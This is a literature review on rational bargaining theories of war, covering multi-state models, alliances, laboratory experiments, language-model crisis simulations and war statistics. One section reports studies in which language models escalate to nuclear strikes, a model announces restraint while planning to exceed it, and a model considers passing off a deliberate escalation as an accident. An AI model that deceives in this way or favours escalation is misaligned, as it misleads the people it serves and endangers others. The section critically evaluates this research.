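State 1's best target is state 2, even though the two almost agree. The attack forces state 2 to fight, state 3 joins in, and state 2 will probably win and set the policy at 0.1. It is hard to think of a government that would attack a like-minded neighbour for this reason. The example assumes that the winner of any war sets the policy for all three states, and that each state in a three-way war fights for itself. Gallop also tries a version where states can fight as allies. War remains possible unless fighting together gives allies a very large advantage, in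 which case the model behaves like one with two sides.

The kind of dispute matters too. Gallop finds that when three states are dividing a good instead of choosing a policy, a peaceful division always exists. This is consistent with the 100-dollar example because the states in his model can't combine against a victim and share what they take.

A third state can also prevent war. In another of Gallop's examples, the threat that state 3 will join a war raises the highest policy state 1 will accept, from 0.375 to 0.625, which is enough to make peace possible. He thinks the prospect of American intervention has a similar effect on China's policy towards Taiwan.

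Gallop ran his model with 6,888,000 combinations of costs, strengths and preferences, and it led to war in 75,051 of them, or about 1 percent. War was more common when the states wanted very different policies and when they were similar in strength. The 1 percent depends on the values he chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real disputes would end in war. But a guarantee that fails in 1 percent of cases is still a useful approximation, and the model gives little reason to think that adding a third state usually makes peace impossible.

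### Will states balance against the strongest?

Long before these models, scholars of the balance of power asked whether states would combine to stop any one of them from dominating. The answer depends partly on the kind of stability in question. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in *The Balance of Power* (1989), distinguish system stability, where no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, where the distribution of power and wealth changes only because some economies grow faster than others.

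The theory builds on *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986), which assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In the model, resources determine strength, and the stronger coalition wins. According to Polborn and Polborn, a 1990 version of the model is stable only if one state has exactly half of the resources. Suppose three states have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the resources. Together, the two smaller states can only match the largest, so they can't defeat it. Neither will help the largest state take anything from the other, because the largest would then have more than half and could defeat them both.

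This result assumes that the side with more resources always wins. If a side with 49 percent of the resources had nearly an even chance of winning, having half would not be special. The 1989 book also considers economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography, which matter a good deal in real politics.

Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) models the same problem as a game where states act separately, without binding alliances. He shows that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that conflicts of interest make them more stable. By his definition of stability, three-state systems are the most stable. This fits the junta model, where members protect each other from elimination because they don't trust their possible allies.

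Wagner (2004) added a third state and coalitions to the bargaining model of war. He found that a system can be stable without balancing, and that if states balance at all, they do so to reduce the risk from changes in military strength that they can't control.

In Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014), three states with full information bargain once and always avoid war, a more reassuring result than Gallop's. The threat of war still determines who allies with whom and how they divide the gains. A stronger ally makes a threat more frightening but also demands a larger share, so a state may prefer a weaker one. Krainin's assumptions guarantee that some stable arrangement exists, whereas in the 100-dollar example none does. Adding a third state therefore removes the general guarantee of peace, but particular assumptions can restore it.

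The peace in that model also depends on nothing changing over time. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of countries bargaining repeatedly while their strength changes, partly by chance and partly because of how much they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the rest. One possible reason, based on Fearon's model of rising powers, is that a state suffers the losses of a war once but benefits from victory in every later period.

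Krainin and Wiseman find that less patient countries can maintain peace more easily if they are equally strong or if something preserves the inequalities between them. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect on peace. In their model, the main danger is shifting power, which can also cause war between two states.

### One signal, several audiences

When a government deals with an opponent in a crisis, its allies, possible allies and other rivals are usually watching too, as Iran was when Saddam Hussein dealt with the United States. The government may need the same act to frighten one state and reassure another.

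*War and diplomacy on the world stage* models a state that wants its enemy to think it is willing to fight and a third state to think it is restrained. Suppose A and B are bargaining over 100 dollars and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost B 5 dollars with the third state's support and 25 without it, and the third state will withdraw its support if B looks eager to fight. If B mobilises to prove its resolve, it loses this support, and A can demand 75 dollars, leaving B with 25. If B appears restrained, it keeps the support, so fighting is worth 45 dollars to it.

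B does better by hiding its willingness to fight, even though A may then demand too much and cause a war. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* finds that states can hide their willingness to fight when diplomatic opposition would greatly raise their costs. When opposition would raise costs only modestly, it discourages risky bluffing instead.

A promise to protect another state may deter an adversary, but it may also make the protected state less willing to compromise. In *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, Trager (2015) finds that such a promise is credible only if emboldening the protected state raises the risk of conflict by more than deterring the adversary reduces it. Otherwise, the promise makes war less likely overall, and a state with no intention of fighting would make it too. The protector therefore has to be strong enough to embolden the protected state, but not so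 strong that deterring the adversary outweighs this effect. A stronger protector can make war more likely, because it can no longer send a credible signal.

Sometimes the main audience for a state's bargaining is a country other than its opponent. *Fighting to Be Friends* considers a state that wants a security commitment from a patron that doubts its loyalty. The state can show that it shares the patron's aims by the way it bargains with a third country. Someone who looked only at the state and that third country might mistake this for stubbornness or a misjudgement of the odds.

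### How alliances spread wars

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), by the political scientists Christensen and Snyder, describes two opposite dangers when there are several great powers. In chain-ganging, which they saw in Europe in 1914, a state follows a reckless ally into war because the ally's defeat would threaten its own security. In buck-passing, which they saw in the 1930s, a state leaves the fighting to others and hopes they will stop the aggressor. They argued that the choice depends on what leaders believe about the next war. Leaders who expect a fast offensive to decide it will think waiting is dangerous, while those who expect defence to be easier will think they can let others fight first.

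The weakest member of the junta faces the same choice when the middle member attacks, and joins because staying out is worse. Polborn and Polborn suggest that Serbia and Austria may have started a war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia and Germany to join once it began. They offer this as one possible interpretation, and their model is about rulers within a state.

War can also spread without an alliance. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* studies a state with rivals on both sides. Private information exists on only one front, but war can break out on both. If the central state starts losing ground to one rival, the other may join in to take advantage. If the central state expects to win, the second rival may attack before the central state becomes too strong. The central state may also start a war on one front to improve its position on the other. The paper uses the Napoleonic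 Wars as an example of a rival joining in and the First World War as an example of a central state attacking first.

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, ask whether any pattern of alliances could prevent such attacks. They call a pattern stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is open to a successful attack.
- No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance.
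- Every existing alliance is needed, so that a country would become vulnerable if it gave one up.

Without trade, no pattern of alliances meets all three conditions. Countries drop alliances they don't currently need, which leaves too few to deter new combinations of attackers. This result depends on alliances being burdensome enough that countries won't keep them just in case. Trade can make peaceful patterns stable by giving countries another reason to keep an alliance and something to lose by attacking a partner.

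Jackson and Nei think this helps explain why wars became rarer after the 1950s. Countries had an average of 2.5 alliances each from 1816 to 1950 and 10.5 from 1951 to 2003. The chance that an alliance would disappear within five years fell from about 30 percent before 1950 to about 5 percent from 1950 on. The yearly rate of war per pair of countries was more than ten times higher in 1820–1959 than in 1960–2000.

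That comparison exaggerates the change. The number of countries in the data rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, which raised the number of pairs from 253 to more than 18,000, and many of the new pairs had little opportunity to fight. Wars per country fell by about two thirds, from 0.012 to 0.004 a year. Nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy may also have contributed to the fall. Jackson and Nei answer that nuclear weapons alone wouldn't explain why alliances became so numerous, but this doesn't show how much of the fall in wars was due to trade.

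Ruggiero, a political scientist at Princeton, finds a more mixed effect in data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014. Economic ties make other countries less willing to join a war, which keeps wars smaller. But attackers then have less to fear from outsiders, so attacks are more common. In Gallop's model, more effective alliances have the opposite effect, making wars rarer but larger.

### What the records of many-sided wars can tell us

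Jackson and Nei find that 40 percent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 that caused over 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries. Yet statistical studies of war often use pairs of countries as their unit of analysis. A war of three countries against two becomes six pairs at war, as if there had been six separate decisions to fight. A country that joined only because its ally was attacked counts the same as the one that started the war. Large wars also get more weight, and because the six pairs aren't independent, the results look more certain than they should.

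Poast criticised this practice in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events* (2010). Treating each war as a contest between two blocs wouldn't fully solve the problem. Jackson and Nei examined 95 wars in which at least one side had three or more countries. None of these wars was fought between two blocs that each had alliances between all their members.

Gallop reports that 2 percent of military disputes with only two participants became wars, compared with about 10 percent of those with exactly three and about 15 percent of all those with more than two. These figures fit his model, but they don't show that extra participants cause war, because countries are more likely to join a dispute that is already serious, and a war that spreads gains participants after it has started.

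Civil wars provide evidence about how wars end. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when more groups can block a settlement. Each additional group has to prefer the deal to fighting, and the others have to judge its strength and aims. A group may also wait for the others to sign, hoping that it will then get a better offer. Jackson and Morelli apply similar reasoning to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, in which each of the two sides contains many factions.

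Scholars have also argued for decades about whether multipolar politics, with three or more major powers, is especially dangerous. Waltz thought two great powers would be safer because each could concentrate on the other and would depend less on its allies. Deutsch and Singer argued in 1964 that more powers could be safer because each could give less attention to any one rival and would have more varied relationships to protect. After the Cold War, scholars extended the debate to a world with one dominant power, and Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* that such a world would not be peaceful either.

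It is hard to tell from history how the number of major powers affects the risk of war, because the modern world has had only one long period with two dominant powers, the Cold War, and both had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it. The formal models don't settle the question either. Wagner's most stable system has three states, while Krainin and Wiseman find no consistent effect of the number of states.

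The distribution of power may matter less than whether states are content with what they have. In a two-state model, Powell (1996) found that the probability of war depends on the gap between the present division of benefits and the division the states expect force to produce. An equal balance of power can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how benefits are divided. If the same holds with more states, counting the great powers is a poor way to predict war.

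### Is the two-state model a good building block?

Defenders of the bargaining model can reply that it is meant to isolate reasons for war between two states, not to describe a whole international system, and that others can add complications later. This is a good defence of private information and commitment problems as explanations, because both can still explain war in models with more states. In Krainin and Wiseman's model, shifting power causes war.

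With more than two states, the bargaining model gives weaker support to the claim that a peaceful deal always exists. The claim still holds if the third state's behaviour doesn't depend on the bargain. For example, if another state is certain to help B, A's chance of winning falls and the bargaining range moves in B's favour, but it doesn't disappear.

If the third state will help whoever makes it the best offer, A's chance of winning depends on the deal, and the proof no longer works. The two-state model is therefore a reasonable guide when outsiders have firmly chosen sides or don't care about the dispute. When outsiders are still open to offers, as third states may be in a rivalry over AI, anyone using the model has to show that a deal exists.

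## What experiments with people and with language models show

The models in the last two sections predict what rational states would do under stated conditions, but they can't show whether anyone bargains that way. This is hard to check by studying wars, because much depends on things historians can't measure, such as how much a leader cares about what happens in ten years. In a laboratory, researchers can set these things. More recently, they have also run simulated crises in which language models (AI systems trained to produce text) play the leaders.

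### Preventive war for a few dollars

People often cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again, since they can punish cheating later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used this idea to explain cooperation between opposing units in the trenches of the First World War. But in Fearon's model of rising and declining powers, a longer future gives the declining side more reason to fight now, because it would face more years of bad terms once its rival became stronger.

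Tingley tested this with 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). He put them in anonymous pairs. In each round, player A offered player B a share of one dollar. If B accepted, they split the dollar as offered, and a computer decided at random whether they would play another round. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent after that. Both players knew all these numbers.

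Each round had a 30 percent chance of leading to another for half of the students and a 70 percent chance for the other half. Fearon's condition predicts peace in the first group and war in the second. At 30 percent, refusing the first offer is worth 80 cents to B on average. An offer of 73 cents is just enough for B to accept, because B can expect another 7 cents from later rounds. At 70 percent, refusing is worth $2.13 on average, while accepting is worth only $1.56 even if A offers the whole first dollar.

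Each student played the other 11 in the session once, then played them all again. The table gives the share of first offers that B refused in the second set of games, when the students had some practice.

| First offer to B | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

The model predicts that the short-future group would never fight and the long-future group always would. Students fought in 51 percent of the pairings where it predicts peace and settled, at least for the first round, in 37 percent of those where it predicts war. The rate of fighting was 12 percentage points higher in the long-future group, but that could be chance. Tingley reports a p-value of 0.08 on a test that looks only for an increase, and the groups barely differed the first time through.

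Low offers explain much of the fighting in the short-future group. The students playing A offered 63 cents on average, and under the model, B should refuse an offer that low. The A players couldn't be sure what B would accept, so some may have risked refusal to get a better deal, as a state does in the risk-return trade-off. Among offers of at least 70 cents, which allow a fairer comparison, the two groups clearly differ (p < 0.01).

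It is harder to explain why so many students with a long future settled. Even someone who expected an equal split in every later round should have refused any first offer below about 97 cents. Some may have disliked the lottery, which left the loser with nothing. Others may not have thought ahead, and little money was at stake. Students in this group earned an average of $24 for about an hour.

Tingley thinks the students learned to play more as the theory predicts. He ran the long-future version again with undergraduates in a game theory class, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who played after the lecture made higher offers and were 9 percent more likely to refuse one, though the margin of error on refusals was wide enough to include no effect. The lecture had covered the standard case, in which a longer future helps people cooperate, and the students didn't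 simply copy it.

This experiment can't show whether an expected shift in power makes fighting more likely, because both groups faced the same shift. The groups differed only in the chance of another round, which also changed how expensive fighting was relative to the prize. The twenty-cent cost of fighting was 14 percent of the whole prize's average value with the short future, but only 6 percent with the long one. Students who ignored the coming shift might still have fought more with the long future because fighting cost less relative to the prize.

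To rule this out, an experimenter needs to decide at random which bargainers face a commitment problem. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) used this design for the laboratory experiments in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*. Tingley's finding about the effect of a longer future also has some outside support. He notes that McBride and Skaperdas (2009) independently found the same relationship using a different model.

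### Would officials play differently?

The students decided alone and knew nothing about their opponents, and the task did not explicitly mention conflict. This design keeps people's opinions about war out of the results, but it leaves out most of what a government has to deal with, including advisers who might correct a leader's mistakes or share them.

Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from his students. The students' choices moved closer to the theory with practice, so leaders, who may have more experience of shifting power, might follow it more closely from the start. He also expects a less liberal group to choose preventive war more often, because earlier research found more support for it among conservatives. That would raise the rate of fighting in both versions of the game without changing the difference between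 them.

These are predictions, and the one study he cites as evidence gives reason for caution. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave people a task that was explicitly about conflict, and different samples looked for different kinds of information. Military officers might therefore play the bare money game much as students do, but handle a crisis differently.

The experiment also provides little evidence about private information. Everyone knew the odds and the costs, so B could bluff only about the lowest offer it would accept.

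### Asking a language model whether to invade

In the simplest studies, researchers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do as the leader of a country. In a full simulated crisis, two or more language models play rival leaders. Each chooses from a list of permitted moves, and a program works out the result of every turn and keeps score.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. They also failed to properly account for differences between opponents.

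In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts push a language model towards war. He wrote five scenarios resembling recent wars and standoffs, and told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power. Each scenario included seven facts, each with two possible values. The chance of a quick victory, for example, was either at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent. GPT-4o-mini answered whether it would invade with a number from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Chupilkin ran each of the 128 combinations of facts 100 times in every scenario, which produced 64,000 answers.

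The average answer was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. High domestic support raised the answer by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, severe economic damage by 7 and heavy civilian casualties by 6. A closing window of opportunity raised it by only 1 point.

Chupilkin says that costs have about half the effect of support and victory, but his own averages show that they have between about a fifth and two fifths of the effect. Any such ranking also depends on the values he chose. His high figure for military deaths was ten times the low one, but only twice the low one for civilian deaths.

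In the bargaining model, a state with better odds of victory gets a better deal, not a war. GPT-4o-mini had no rival to bargain with, so it could only invade or leave things as they were. The experiment therefore measures how attractive war looks, which is only one part of the bargaining model. Domestic support had the largest effect, but a model that treats states as unitary actors leaves it out. That result fits better with Fearon's remark that some signals work only because leaders answer to an audience at home.

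The results also varied considerably between language models. Chupilkin repeated one scenario, in which a great power considers invading a neighbour that is moving towards a rival alliance, with four other models. The table gives the average score and how many points each fact added or subtracted.

| Language model | Average score | High chance of victory | High domestic support | Universal condemnation | Closing window |
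|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | +26.4 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 | +6.2 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 | +18.7 | −7.6 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | +13.5 | −6.6 | +1.8 |

Chupilkin calls these results remarkably consistent, which seems too strong. All five models gave higher scores when domestic support was high. But GPT-4o almost never chose to invade, condemnation had the most effect on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, and a better chance of victory made Claude Sonnet less willing to attack. The closing window, the factor closest to fear of decline, had almost no effect on some models but was the strongest influence on Claude Sonnet.

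The wording is also a problem. All five scenarios end by asking whether to order "an invasion of Country B", but in one of them Country B is the partner that has asked for help. That scenario got the highest average score, 43, so GPT-4o-mini was probably responding to the general sense of the story rather than to the question as written.

### How a simulated nuclear crisis works

Payne ran 21 games between three more recent language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. One side led State Alpha, which had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had the larger army. Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

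Every turn had three stages. Each side assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They could see what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and the program reminded them of major betrayals for longer.

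The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. For scoring, each action had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the language models saw only the descriptions. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A five-point lead won the game outright. Some scenarios also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

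Payne also added a version of what Clausewitz called friction. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced by accident with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
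| Average action level without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action level with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games where it reached level 450 (a limited nuclear strike) or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |

The wins exclude games a model played against a copy of itself. The last row slightly overstates the use of nuclear weapons, because two of the actions above 450 are threats to attack cities, not attacks. Payne reports that at least one side crossed this threshold in 95 percent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

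### Signals and deception

Announcements in these games carried no penalty, so in a single encounter they would be what game theorists call cheap talk. But the games lasted many turns and each side could check its opponent's record, so both had a reason to build a reputation. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but when it took actions between 200 and 500 on the scale, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. A state in Fearon's model has the same incentive to mislead its rival.

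In games without a deadline, opponents treated GPT-5.2 as credible and predicted that it would hold back, so they escalated. A state that reveals a low willingness to fight should expect the same response from its rival.

Opponents usually did not back down after a threat. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them, compared with 25 percent of actions at the nuclear level. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. To judge whether threats worked, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

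The scoring also made it difficult to send a costly signal. In Payne's game, escalating wins territory, so even a side unwilling to fight a nuclear war has a reason to escalate. The risk of accidents makes bluffing somewhat more dangerous, but it doesn't remove this reward.

Accidents created another kind of private information. Claude wrote in one explanation that the opponent didn't know an earlier escalation was accidental, and that this might help disguise a deliberate one. A state that wanted to calm things down after an accident would have trouble proving it, because a deliberate attacker could make the same claim.

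### Learning about an opponent

Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression, and Gemini too much.

Some of the worst forecasting errors came just before deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and often did less than it had announced. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

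Gemini's forecast used the evidence from earlier turns, but GPT-5.2's past restraint was poor evidence of what it would do next. A losing side gains less from restraint near the end of a game, when it has no time left to recover. A rational player in the bargaining model would have considered its opponent's new incentives as well as its record.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline because of its training. Companies train language models partly on human ratings that reward harmless answers, which may have made GPT-5.2 hold back until defeat was close. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story that came with it. One deadline scenario warned both sides that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and another said that defeat would destroy the regime.

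### Why none of them compromised

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No language model chose any of them. The mildest action any of them chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves. Payne finds this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions hard to choose, or that the language models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

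The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The two sides could propose a ceasefire, but they had no way to end the game by agreeing on a division of the territory. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory decided the winner, and any territory one side gained was lost by the other. There was therefore no bargaining range, and a side that gave up ground got nothing in return. The same rules explain why restrained players lost, so GPT-5.2's defeats are weak evidence for Payne's view that rivals exploit restraint in real politics.

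The scenarios also discouraged compromise. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. Another stated that failure to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne found talk of closing windows of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power. He counts this as evidence for power transition theory, which predicts that rising powers will take risks and declining ones will fight to keep their status. But one of Claude's explanations that he quotes attributes the idea of a passing opportunity to the scenario. Gemini's explanations similarly describe its own style as unpredictable and full of bravado, which is how the instructions described the leader of State Beta.

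Payne anticipates the objection that the language models were repeating Cold War strategy from their training. He answers that the models played both states and still behaved very differently from one another under the same instructions. This is good evidence that the instructions didn't fully determine their behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models worked out a strategy from the situation. Models trained differently could imitate the same strategic writing in different ways.

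His claim that deception and reasoning about the opponent's beliefs appeared without prompting is too strong. The instructions asked each side, every turn, how well its opponent judged its credibility, and allowed its action to differ from its announcement.

The study included only 21 games, so some of its conclusions rest on very few cases. Payne argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, citing the game between two copies of Claude, which reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for the full 40 turns without either side winning outright.

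### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Tingley's students fought more when the future was longer, whereas GPT-5.2 escalated more when the end was near. Differences in the games' rules can explain much of this apparent conflict. With a long future, students who waited would have to live with bad terms for more rounds. GPT-5.2 could wait when it had many turns left, but a deadline made its losses final. Both results fit the idea that a side fights when it expects waiting to leave it worse off. The fit is loose, however, because the deadline hardly changed how far Claude and Gemini escalated.

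Many students also settled when fighting would have paid better, while the language models never made a concession. Incentives may explain most of this difference, because the students earned money by settling and the language models gained nothing. The study by Lamparth and colleagues is more useful because it compared experts and language models in the same scenario, and it found the language models more aggressive. But it tested systems from 2024 or earlier, and Chupilkin's five models differed enough from one another that it is risky to assume later systems behave the same way.

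The two designs have opposite weaknesses. Tingley set exact payoffs, so we can calculate what a rational player would do and count the mistakes, but his students had almost nothing to hide from each other. Payne's language models could bluff and build reputations, but he didn't specify how much they should value territory compared with avoiding nuclear war, so we can't say whether a nuclear strike was a mistake or a sensible way to win the game.

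A better comparison would give people and language models the same game, with a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Researchers could describe the game first in terms of money and then as an international crisis. If the models settled over money but fought in the crisis, the wording would be the likely cause.

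## What statistics on past wars show

Real wars have much higher stakes than laboratory games, but datasets on war don't record what each government would have settled for or how strong it expected its rival to become. If B can hide its cost of war from A, which has strong reasons to find out, a scholar using published figures a century later is unlikely to discover it.

Lists of wars also leave out the cases where bargaining worked. In the earlier risk-return example, B fought only if war would cost it less than 0.15 of the prize. The average cost across all possible Bs was 0.2, but among those that fought it was only 0.075. Someone who studied only the wars would greatly underestimate the usual cost of fighting for states like B. A state so strong that its neighbours always give way would never appear in the data.

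### Gartzke's coin toss

Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that better data wouldn't solve the problem, because the theory itself places the outbreak of war in the error term, the part of a statistical model that its variables don't explain.

Anything both sides know about their strength or resolve will affect the deal they make, so it can't explain why they failed to make one. War must therefore come from something one side doesn't know about the other, and a state can't act on what it doesn't know. Gartzke compares a rational state to an archer who has already adjusted for everything that regularly affects the arrow, so the remaining misses are random.

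Gartzke illustrates this with Fearon's 100-dollar example. A knows that war would cost it 20 dollars, but knows only the range of B's possible costs. In Gartzke's proof, A demands the most that a B with average costs would accept. If every cost in the range is equally likely, there is a 50 percent chance that B's costs are below average and it will fight. He concludes that forecasters can rule out war between states with no quarrel or no means of fighting, but that in the remaining crises their best predictions will be right about half the time.

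The fifty-fifty figure is wrong unless war costs A nothing, because the proof ignores A's cost of war when it works out A's demand. Suppose B's cost is between 0 and 40 dollars, and fighting is worth 30 dollars to A. Gartzke's A would demand 70 dollars, which B accepts half the time, so the demand is worth 50 dollars to A on average. If A demands 60 dollars instead, B accepts three times out of four, and the demand is worth 52.50. A should therefore demand 60 dollars, which carries a 25 percent risk of war.

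So the risk of war depends on things that governments know and scholars can sometimes estimate. A weaker form of Gartzke's central point still holds. Neither A nor an outsider with the same information can tell whether a particular B will fight, but both can work out that about a quarter of Bs will.

### Can the theory still be wrong?

Gartzke argued that any conditions a theory identifies as leading to war must sometimes lead to peace, so case studies in which they did, even a series of them, can't refute the theory. He also warned against concluding in hindsight that a state must have been highly resolved because it fought, since this assumes what the researcher is trying to show.

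The theory can still be falsified. An insurer that can't predict which young drivers will crash this year may nevertheless be wrong about whether young drivers crash more often than older ones. Similarly, a theory of war can be wrong about which groups of states fight more often, or about how long their wars last. Gartzke himself recommended large samples that include peaceful cases, and suggested comparing pairs of states that can easily signal their resolve with pairs that can't.

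It is harder to know what rate of war the theory predicts. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, in work they presented in 2026, show that more private information doesn't have to mean more war. In their model, states can pay to learn things privately. The risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, even though states then have less private information than when learning is cheap. Finding no link between private information and war would therefore not refute the theory.

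The theory makes probabilistic predictions, but a supporter can usually blame a bad result on how uncertainty was measured. The most useful tests check several predictions at once, because a pattern of bad results is harder to explain away than a single one.

### Expected shifts in power

Gartzke also doubted that commitment problems explain many wars. Suppose A attacks because B is about to overtake it, and the attack cripples B. A now can't credibly promise to leave B alone, so there is no clear reason for the war to stop. If some later settlement solves the problem, fully informed states could have agreed to it before fighting. He concluded that uncertainty causes most preventive wars, and that the rest must be fights to the finish, which states would nearly always avoid because they are so destructive.

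He gives too little weight to the fact that war can destroy the army or industry that would have made B dangerous. A peaceful settlement that leaves them intact can't give A the same security. B could in principle pay A in advance, as Gartzke suggests, but it may not have enough to offer. Still, his argument leads to the useful prediction that wars that begin because of a commitment problem should be unusually long and costly and should often end in conquest.

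To test whether such wars happen, a researcher needs to know what leaders expected, not just how power had already changed. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model that forecasts states' future power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning against another rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's model predicts.

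However, the forecasts come from a statistical model, and leaders may have expected something else. The forecasts also rely on the usual measures of military capability, which may predict victory poorly. Hostility could also produce the same pattern, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to build up its forces, and its forecast strength would then rise shortly before the attack.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends an earlier study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. It reports evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though it also makes war more expensive. The paper's model implies that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one. The evidence is about interest rates, so it supports that claim only indirectly.

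There are also theoretical reasons to expect few clear cases. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large, rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. States can create a military shift by arming, but *When do power shifts lead to war* points out that a state won't start a build-up if its rival can see it and will attack to stop it. Preventive war then requires uncertainty about whether the state is arming. The more effective such a war would be, the more likely it is that the victim wasn't arming. In these cases, private information and a commitment problem cause war together, so a statistical test that assigns each war a single cause will misclassify some wars.

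### Do states learn by fighting?

If private information causes a war, fighting should help to end it, because battles reveal what the two sides wouldn't tell each other. *How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev 2004) tested this on 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. Slantchev predicted that more uncertainty would make wars longer, and that longer wars would end worse for the state that started them, because it would gradually learn that it had to offer better terms.

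Slantchev couldn't observe uncertainty, so he used the balance of military personnel before the war instead. Both sides should have a good idea of who will win when one army is much larger, and be less sure when the armies are equal. In an August 2003 presentation of the study, he reported a coefficient of 1.17 on military parity, which means that a war between equal armies should last about 3.2 times as long as one between extremely unequal armies, with other factors held constant. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.1 to about 9 times.

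Wars that were expected to last longer also tended to end worse for the initiator. Slantchev's model put 61 percent of the wars in the correct category of defeat, concessions, gains or victory, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common result. Losses during the war predicted the outcome better than prewar resources did. An initiator with more resources still tended to do badly if it was losing soldiers faster than its opponent.

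The main weakness is the measure of uncertainty, because two equal armies will take longer to defeat each other even if each knows everything about the other. A second measure, which compared the two sides' populations, should also have predicted longer wars if uncertainty was what prolonged them. Its estimated effect was in the opposite direction, though small enough to be due to chance.

Physical factors also help explain how long wars last. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that factors such as military strategy, terrain and capabilities mattered more than the type of government. Slantchev also found that rough terrain strongly predicted longer wars. His model's typical error was 3.8 months, compared with 5.1 months for Bennett and Stam's, but even 3.8 months is large when half of the wars he studied lasted less than 5.6 months.

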